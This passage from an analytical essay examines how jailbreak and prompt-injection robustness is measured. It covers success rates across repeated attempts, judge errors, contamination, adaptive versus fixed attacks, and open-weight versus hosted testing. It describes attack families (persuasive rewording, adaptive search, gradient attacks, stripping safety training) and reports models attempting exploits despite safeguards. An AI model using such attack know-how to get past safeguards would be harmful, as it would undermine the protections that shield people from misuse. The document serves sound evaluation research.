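They also sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which also gave each jailbreak about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% against the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak beat a defence after 50 tries should first check how often repeating the plain request succeeds.

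### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The formula assumes that every target is equally easy to break, and real results can differ a lot from its predictions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 charts results from a Gray Swan benchmark for tool-using AI agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

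*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, counts success by target behaviour. Each of its 44 targets is something the agent should never do, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. A target counts as broken after 100 attempts if at least one worked.

The table compares the reported rates with two simple models. In the first, every attempt on every target has a 4.7% chance of success. In the second, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of targets and no chance on the rest.

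| Attempts | Reported | All targets alike | 37% of targets never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The second model fits almost perfectly, which suggests that Opus 4.5's weaknesses are concentrated in some targets, though other patterns would also fit. These figures don't show whether the targets that withstood 100 attempts are safe or would be breached on the 500th.

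A reader can't convert a success rate at one number of attempts into a rate at another. Suppose one model fails 5% of the time on every target, while another always fails on 5% of targets and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt attack success rate of 5%. After 100 attempts per target, the rate is about 99% for the first model and still 5% for the second.

Published comparisons mix such figures. A table in VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives single-attempt success rates for coding of 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for o1, an older OpenAI model. The 4.7% is from the tool-use benchmark, and Anthropic's own single-attempt figures for coding were 0.3% with extended thinking and 0.7% without. The 89% is from outside testers who attacked GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and the 5% is from a test of requests for malicious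 code. Putting the three figures in one row is hard to justify, since the article itself warns that differences in method make direct comparison difficult.

### Requests that are not harmful

A success rate also means little if the requests don't represent the harm at issue. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, yet models answered 31% to 52% of them with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy of the time, and judged that answering would clearly violate it for one request, arguably for seven, and clearly not for two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat OpenAI's rules.

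The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model resists 95% of attacks in biology and 80% in cybersecurity, its biology safeguards may be better, or the biology requests may have been easier to recognise as harmful. Test-makers rarely try to match the difficulty of requests across subjects.

### What a judge's errors do to a rate

The judge can distort a rate even when the requests and the number of attempts are right. Write α for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f for the share of failures that it counts as successes. On average, the tester will observe

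observed rate = tα + f(1 − α).

FAR.AI's check of its judge against 600 hand-labelled responses provides real values for t and f. Timm and colleagues had reviewers take a second, blind look at the 84 on which the red-teamers and the judge disagreed. In the final count, the judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so f is 0.023 and t is 0.764. Rearranging the formula gives

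α = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is an observed success rate of 75%. If the errors applied uniformly, the true rate at that threshold would be (0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 98%, so a jailbreak would have to work nearly every time to count as universal. An observed rate of 2% could consist entirely of false alarms.

That correction depends heavily on the errors being uniform, as FAR.AI's sampling shows. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had and hadn't flagged as successes. By the final labels, 188 of the 194 flagged responses (97%) and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones (28%) were real jailbreaks. If those two percentages, rather than the miss rate, stay the same across attacks, then an observed success rate of 75% implies a true rate of 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.28, or about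 80%. The same check therefore supports either 98% or 80%, depending on an assumption that FAR.AI did not test. The second review also slightly favoured the judge, because it covered only the disagreements and so could remove errors from the judge's record but not add any.

The judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because none of their 200 sampled responses was a real jailbreak. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models, but for missed jailbreaks they can show this only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the miss rates were 23.0% and 24.7%. The judge probably missed few jailbreaks from the strongest models, though, because finding none in 200 randomly chosen responses means, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of such responses were jailbreaks.

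False alarms also build up over repeated attempts, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and 100 attempts per request, a perfect defence would appear to fail on about 90% of requests (1 − 0.977^100) if the false alarms were independent. Testers can avoid this by rechecking every apparent success, though missed successes would still go uncounted. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this after hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

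### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Errors that differ between defences are more serious, because they can put the defences in the wrong order. Suppose attacks truly succeed 40% of the time against defence A and 30% against defence B. Harmful answers that get past A tend to include warnings, so the judge detects only 60% of the successful attacks, though it never counts a failed attack as a success. A's observed rate is therefore 24%. For B, the judge detects 95% of the successful attacks and counts 5% of the failed ones as successes, which gives 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 32%. A then looks safer than B, although attacks succeed against it more often.

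A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make them appear to differ in robustness when they don't. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. But the observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

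Such reversals happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak by Andriushchenko and colleagues that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the judge applied fixed rules. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

In another case, human checking removed most of a difference. Guan and colleagues (2024) had compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated the results from the published chart. By the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers, whose results were in the paper's appendix, put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The automated judge had been harsher on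 Claude. (Beyer and colleagues accept the paper's overall findings, which also rest on larger internal tests.)

They then ran two widely used judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the judges' success rates varied by model, reaching 24 percentage points for some models, even among four derived from the same Mistral model. At least one judge must therefore be stricter on some models than on others.

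### GuidedBench and the meaning of success

Judges also disagree because researchers have never agreed on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Many studies searched each response for telltale phrases. StrongREJECT, a set of requests and a judge published in 2024, was a reaction to "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model seems to comply but provides nothing useful. Its judge scores responses on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer is.

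*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that phrase-searching was the most common method of judging answers. Its own judge, GuidedEval, scores each answer against a checklist written for that question from the attacker's point of view. A checklist has an average of 4.3 items that a useful answer would contain, and the score is the share of those items present.

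To compare judges, they collected responses that had failed in recognisable ways and measured how often each judge labelled them as successes. The table gives this rate for three of the five kinds of failure, and a lower rate is better.

| Judge | Rephrases the request without answering | Gives only general advice | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 88% | 36% | 73% |
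| Search for agreeable phrases | 34% | 62% | 66% |
| HarmBench | 64% | 13% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 17% | 25% | 39% |
| GuidedEval | 5% | 9% | 7% |

StrongREJECT was much better than HarmBench's judge on rephrased requests and worse on the other two kinds of failure. This matters for comparing defences because they probably make answers fail in different ways. A model trained to give safe partial help will produce more general advice. A filter that paraphrases prompts may cause more misunderstandings, and StrongREJECT would then record failures of the defence that did not happen.

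The choice of judge also changed the ranking of attacks. For attacks that need no access to a model's internals, searching for refusal phrases gave almost the reverse of GuidedEval's order. The judges based on language models mostly agreed with one another, so rankings based on refusal phrases are the most suspect.

Earlier studies reported success rates above 90% for some attacks, while the best one scored about 30% on GuidedBench. The two figures measure different things, which is the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. GuidedBench has its own questions and models, and it gives partial credit. An attack that always produced 30% of the checklist would score 30%, but a judge that answers only yes or no might score the same attack at zero or 100%. The gap therefore does not show that two-thirds of the earlier successes were false.

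### Chance and unreported settings

Many tests are also too small to separate similar defences. Beyer and colleagues note that common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. By the usual sample-size formula, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 10% needs about 430 requests for each defence, and about 3,800 to separate 2% from 3%.

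Testing both defences on the same requests can reduce these numbers, because the tester can then look only at the requests where the results differ. Making more attempts on each request helps much less, because even a thousand attempts on ten requests provide little information about how the defences handle other requests.

Differences between published success rates can be misleading when the samples are small. In Anthropic's test of computer-use agents, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, it succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without additional safeguards and 92.9% with them. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and that the two results would therefore differ by a single scenario. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking,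 the attacker's success rate was 0%, and Anthropic says that the model fully saturated the benchmark. But at 95% confidence, zero successes in 14 scenarios is compatible with attacks working in up to about 19% of similar scenarios.

These calculations account only for chance, and small technical choices can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient attack on Llama 3.1 with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Part of this spread may be chance, because each setup was tested on only 100 requests. Without the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation), the rate was 47%.

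In a test on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token lowered an attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. A researcher who made that mistake while testing a new defence could easily credit the defence with the drop. Papers often leave such details out, so a reader may have no way of noticing the error.

### Can a standard protocol meet the objection?

Supporters of shared baselines can reply that most of these problems have known remedies. A protocol can set the number of attempts, the requests, the judge and the model's settings in advance. FAR.AI's protocol does most of this, and its main result would hold even with a considerably worse judge. The expert's attacks included hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and none against Claude Fable 5. The two models could be equally weak only if the judge had missed far more successes on Fable 5 than on Grok, and the check on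 earlier Claude and GPT models found no sign of hidden successes. Beyer and colleagues also accept that small tests can reveal large effects, and that cheap experiments help researchers try new ideas quickly.

Chouldechova and colleagues think standardisation helps but isn't enough. Two testers can follow the same procedure and still get a misleading result if the judge treats one defence's answers differently. The same happens if a developer has trained on the test questions, since the later score no longer measures what the earlier one did.

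A valid comparison can sometimes use different procedures. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, a tester would need one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French. The same reasoning supports comparing defences under equal attackers, even if their attacks differ. The tester would then have to check the judge separately for each defence and each type of attack, because a new attack may produce answers unlike any the judge has seen. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand, which takes little time. That may be too few when successes are rare, as FAR.AI's 200 responses from strong models showed.

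The remedies work only if testers report what they did. To let readers judge whether two success rates are comparable, a report needs to state:

- what counts as success, with examples of borderline responses and how the tester scored them
- where the requests came from, how many the tester dropped and why, and how often the model answers them with no attack
- what the attacker knew, could reach and could spend
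- how many attempts each request received and how the tester combined them, preferably with rates at several numbers of attempts
- which judge the tester used, and its false-alarm and miss rates for each defence, including how the tester chose the responses for checking
- the exact version of the model and its defences, the system prompt, and the sampling and reasoning settings
- the number of separate requests and a confidence interval

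Few reports provide all of this, and readers usually can't reconstruct it. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A log with one line per attempt, giving the request's identifier, the type of attack and the verdict, would let anyone recalculate the success rate for one attempt or for 50. Developers could publish such a log without the dangerous text, but anyone who wanted to try a different judge would still need the responses.

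## Whether rankings on known attacks hold for new ones

Even a fully documented test usually relies on attacks that were public before it began, and developers may have trained their defences on those attacks. Such a test probably makes every defence look stronger than it is. But a buyer who only has to choose between defences can tolerate that if the test ranks them correctly.

Suppose three defences have attack success rates of 2%, 5% and 10% on known attacks. If new attacks succeed 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the old rates greatly overstated the protection but ranked the defences correctly. If the new rates are 90%, 40% and 60%, the defence that looked best is the worst. The rise in attack success from near zero to over 90% that Nasr and colleagues found is evidence that known attacks can overstate protection. It is little evidence about whether rankings change, because they often used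 different benchmarks for different defences.

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of defences and d is the difference between a defence's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Nine guard models on public and new prompts

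Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the other 145 were new ones written for the study, most of them harmful requests disguised as business or research. The table gives the share of prompts that each guard classified correctly, with its rank in brackets. The paper's breakdown leaves out the tenth guard, LlamaGuard-7B.

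| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% (1) | 33.8% (5) | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% (2) | 41.5% (4) | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% (3) | 46.9% (3) | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% (4) | 27.6% (7) | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% (5) | 24.1% (9) | 49% | 19% |
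| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% (6) | 51.0% (1) | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% (7) | 29.7% (6) | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% (8) | 49.7% (2) | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% (9) | 24.8% (8) | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard lost 57.2 points and fell from first to fifth, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5 and rose from eighth to second. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.10, so the public ranking would have been almost useless for predicting the new one.

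Much of that reshuffling comes from the different mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores far better on the public set without catching more attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its detection of harmful prompts seems to have dropped by only about 3 points. The last two columns are estimates from Young's overall figures, on the assumption that each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts about as well as the other harmless ones. Qwen3Guard's collapse remains after this correction, but the rank correlation between those two columns is nearly 0.6, which contradicts the claim that the public order meant nothing.

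The two guards that lead on new prompts are also the worst at recognising harmless ones. They classified about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, while the other seven each classified at least 88% correctly. Some of the new prompts are ambiguous. One of Young's examples is a general question about protection against social engineering, which an honest user could easily ask. A guard that flags many prompts, harmful or not, will score well on prompts like that.

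Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and, by Young's count, allowed 12.5%. It gave no usable verdict on the remaining prompts, which were more than a third of the total. In 11.1% of its responses, it started answering the request like a chat assistant. Young's scoring counts a missing verdict as an error, but a service could block any prompt that doesn't get a verdict, and this guard would then look much stronger.

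With only 145 new prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too large to rank the top three, but Qwen3Guard, which scored 17 points below the leader, probably does perform worse than it.

### Memorised tests, harder prompts and familiar style

Young suspects test contamination, meaning that a guard was trained on the public test prompts, but does not claim to have proved it. The new prompts may simply have been harder. They avoid openly harmful wording, and Young wrote them expecting such framings to get past the guards.

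Results on the public prompts suggest that difficulty matters. Across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the categories from JailbreakBench but 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023. Both sets were public before Young's test, so being public evidently did not by itself make a prompt easy. A fairer test for contamination would use new prompts written to the same specification as the old ones, so that only their familiarity differed.

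A guard can also do well on a familiar test without having seen any of its items. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. The ordinary test trains a classifier on part of every dataset and scores it on the rest. The stricter test trains it on all but one dataset and scores it on the one left out. The scores below are the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

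| Model supplying the activations | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On familiar datasets the four are nearly tied, with Llama last by a very small margin. On held-out datasets Llama is clearly second. The scores on familiar datasets were too close for the ordinary test to rank the four.

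One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin is cautious about this explanation, though, because removing the 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the score.

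### Two cases where the order held

The best-known evidence for stable rankings comes from FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of their random attacks and those chosen by an expert, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in five domains each. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the rank correlation was 0.93. They conclude that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found.

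The high correlation is useful to a developer deciding which domain to repair first, but it is weak evidence about ranking defences. The ten pairs include only two services, so most of the agreement is about which domains are weak. The expert also used the same 67 techniques as the random search and did not tailor the attacks to either model, so the attacks were new combinations of known ideas, and all of them were static. We therefore can't use the high correlation to predict what would happen with an attacker who brought a new technique or learned from refusals.

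*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* included adaptive attackers and tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Fable 5 was more robust to each of three types of attack. Fixed disguises such as encodings succeeded in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5 and 0.17% on Opus 4.8. A single persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.4% on Fable 5 and 3.0% on Opus 4.8, and an adaptive search in 5.0% and 8.5%.

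The order was less stable within individual categories of harm. With persuasion, Fable 5 did better in all ten categories, but with adaptive search Opus 4.8 did better in three, by margins small enough to be chance. Fable 5 also gave no response to 44% of the attempts in the persuasion and search tests. Among the requests each model did answer, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty reply does stop the attacker, so the overall order is still right for misuse, but Fable 5's lead may have come largely from leaving more requests unanswered.

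### Fifteen rounds against three models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tracked how three models ranked as the attacker got more tries. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as reviewing expenses, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. The attacker is also a language model, and it sees its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Each of the three models played both roles, for 945 battles in total.

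The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won after each number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, which they later revised.)

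Gemini is last in every row, so its place in the first round matched the later ones. But that first ranking rested on three successes in 315 battles, too few to rule out luck. Opus and GPT-5.4 swap places between rounds 10 and 15, and the difference between them could also be due to chance. Their order also depends on the scoring rule. Under a broader rule that searches the whole output for forbidden text, the attacker won 15% of battles against Opus and 11% against GPT-5.4.

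Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, an attacker with access to its history won 13 of 36 battles, while one without it won none of 36, although both had 15 attempts.

Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the overall ranking doesn't show. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, the attacker won 30 of 60 battles against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In one about forged reviewer scores, it won none of 60 against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. A fixed test with more scenarios like the password one could easily have ranked Gemini first.

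Jain and colleagues then turned adaptive attacks into static ones by saving 62 successful sequences of inputs and replaying each one three times against all three models. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded.

| Model the attacks were found on | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 3% | 69% | 72% |
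| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Overall, the saved attacks worked 67% of the time on the model they came from and 12% on the others. A tester who collected attacks by breaking Opus would rank Opus least robust, while one who collected them from either of the other models would rank it most robust. Public collections are skewed in the same way, towards attacks that work on the models people were targeting when they wrote them.

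Leaving out the attacks found on the model under test reduces this bias. The success rates are then 3% for Opus, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Gemini, the same ranking as after 15 live rounds. The agreement is only suggestive because each model then faces a different set of attacks, but the correction takes little effort and other testers could try it.

### Seven defences under fixed and adaptive attack

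*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* comes closest to a direct test. It ran seven existing defences against five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The table gives average attack success rates on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
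| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| No defence | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

On both models, PIGuard is the best of the seven defences under fixed attack and the worst under adaptive attack. The rank correlation between fixed and adaptive results is about 0.1 for Qwen and −0.1 for Llama.

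Those correlations depend heavily on PIGuard, and rise to about 0.8 and 0.5 without it. They also depend on using averages. Ranking the seven defences instead by the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack on each gives a correlation of about 0.7 for Qwen and −0.5 for Llama. With only seven defences, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

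The two tests also used different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that were chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the cases rather than the attackers.

The results show that rankings can reverse by a wide margin. On Qwen, Prompt Sandwiching did far worse than PIGuard under fixed attack (17% against 3%) but far better under adaptive attack. A more ordinary problem is that defences can be nearly tied under fixed attack but differ widely under adaptive attack. PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON were within a point of one another on Qwen under fixed attack, and up to 21 points apart under adaptive attack.

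### Keeping a test unfamiliar

The obvious remedy is to keep the test items private, as Gray Swan does, but then outsiders can't check them. The items also may not stay private when the target is a hosted service, because the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could log them. MLCommons compromises by releasing practice items and holding back the scored ones. Jain and colleagues did the same in a competition, with ten scenarios for development and 21 for the final scoring.

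Regularly replacing the attacks limits the damage from leaks. But if attack success rates fall from 10% to 5% between editions, either the defences improved or the new attacks are weaker. To find out which, the tester has to rerun old defences on the new edition, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. New test items don't guarantee a useful ranking either. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 AI benchmarks in which the leading models' scores had bunched together on 55% of benchmarks more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old.

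Holding out a whole family of attacks is a stricter test than holding out individual prompts. For example, a tester might train a classifier on encodings and role-play, then score it on persuasion. This shows whether the defence has learned anything beyond the style of its examples, but the tester must be able to retrain it. Fomin had to train a new classifier for each dataset left out, which takes minutes for a simple probe but could be impractical for a large guard model. Someone testing a commercial filter can't retrain it and usually doesn't know what its developer trained it on. The best available substitute is to test it with a technique that became public after the filter's release, though the developer may have found the technique privately before then.

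None of these remedies includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. Fomin points out that a defence can do well on unfamiliar prompts and still fail against someone who studies it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could largely settle whether rankings on known attacks hold for new ones by ranking the same defences under static and adaptive attacks at several attack budgets and reporting the correlation at each budget. They would need many more defences than anyone has used so far. With 20 defences, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92, which is wide but excludes zero.

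Every defence should protect the same main model and face the same harmful requests in the static and adaptive conditions, without the drop from 420 cases to 40. The static condition needs two sets of attacks, one that was public before the developers trained their defences and one written afterwards to the same specification. If the defences rank differently on the two sets, familiarity with the public attacks is the likely reason. The adaptive attackers should start from the static attacks.

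The budgets might be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries per request. He et al. found that even the ranking of attacks can change between five calls and 100, so a single budget could mislead. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) found that rankings at one attack strength were brittle, and instead ranked defences by their robustness across the whole range of strengths. Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to fix their budgets in advance, which would also stop anyone from choosing a budget that favours a particular defence.

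With 100 requests, 20 defences and a budget of 1,000 queries per request against each defence, one adaptive attacker would need up to two million queries. Results for smaller budgets need no extra queries, because the tester can take them from the same logs, as Jain and colleagues did with their rounds.

The tester should also run the adaptive test twice, with independent attackers. If the two adaptive rankings agree at only 0.7, a static ranking can't reasonably be expected to agree with either much better. Since buyers mostly care about the top of the list, the tester should report how much protection they would lose by choosing the defence that ranks first in the static test. In the test of seven defences, choosing PIGuard over MetaSecAlign would have raised the success rate of adaptive attacks by 21 percentage points on Qwen and 14 on Llama.

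If the correlation stayed high up to 1,000 queries, a fixed test that takes little compute would be good enough for choosing between defences, even if it overstated how robust they all were. If the correlation was high at ten queries and then fell, the fixed ranking would still help in choosing a defence against casual misuse, but not against anyone willing to spend an afternoon on the attack.

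## What unequal access does to a comparison

An experimenter who puts 20 defences around one model can give every attacker the same access. Most published comparisons involve different companies' products, and attackers seldom have the same access to each. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers. Developers also differ in whether they show outside testers their classifiers' verdicts or give them only the access any customer has.

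Three parties' access matters:

- An attacker's access to the defended system determines which attacks are possible.
- A tester's access to the system and its settings determines which of those attacks the test can include, and whether anyone can tell which layer stopped them.
- A developer's access to the model's internals, reasoning and usage data determines which defences it can build.

Two tests can therefore have the same stated threat model but different attackers in practice. "An amateur with one month and $1,000" is much more dangerous if they can download the model, and will look less dangerous if the developer closed the tester's account in the first week.

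### Ranking hosted and open-weight models together

Someone who attacks a hosted model has to send text to a company that can log it, block it and close the account. Downloading an open-weight model avoids this. The attacker can then make as many attempts as their hardware allows, leave out any filter, compute gradients, and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

A low rate of compliance with direct harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is robust. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of such requests, but with up to 99.4% under one attack.

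In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that ranks both proprietary and open-weight models. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate how a motivated person could use each model.

This policy measures the whole service for a hosted model but little more than safety training for an open-weight one. If the hosted model scores 20 points higher, the lead could come from better training, the classifiers around it, or both. That may not matter to someone worried about misuse, since it would be odd to credit an open-weight model with a filter that an attacker wouldn't install.

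But a motivated person with their own copy could also remove the model's safety training. The index doesn't simulate that, so it probably makes open-weight models look safer than they are against such an attacker. It may also make them look less safe than they would be in a product whose host adds classifiers. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate chart of open-weight models, where differences are easier to interpret because none of the models has an external classifier.

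FAR.AI leaves open-weight models out of its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues note that an attacker can directly manipulate how an open-weight model runs, whereas the provider of a hosted model can add layers of defence beyond safety training. Every company on the leaderboard could add those layers, so the results show how well each one used that opportunity.

The leaderboard can show which of four services is weakest, but not which option is weakest overall, because an attacker may use an open-weight model that isn't on it.

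### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, and its access arrangements depend on what it wants to measure.

Its most recent such evaluation, conducted jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, covered Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before the planned release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. The two institutes tested the closed US models with system safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the evaluation can't show whether those safeguards were better than Kimi K3's.

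Earlier that month, CAISI had tested safeguards directly for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud services, with the safeguards the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards, which is essentially Artificial Analysis's policy. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

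GLM-5.2's results depended heavily on the kind of request:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model.
- It never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits as an agent, over as many as 300 turns.
- It answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

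The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark.

The biology result doesn't show whether the US models had better safety training or just better filters. CAISI could probably have found out by putting the same biology questions to the versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used for its capability tests, which had system safeguards disabled. If those versions had answered about as often as GLM-5.2, the filters would account for most of the gap.

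CAISI describes its figures for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, since it tried only prompts and did not remove any model's safety training. The US models' figures are also lower bounds, because a better jailbreak might exist. But a person with GLM-5.2's weights can use a whole class of methods that CAISI did not try, so the bound is probably much looser for that model.

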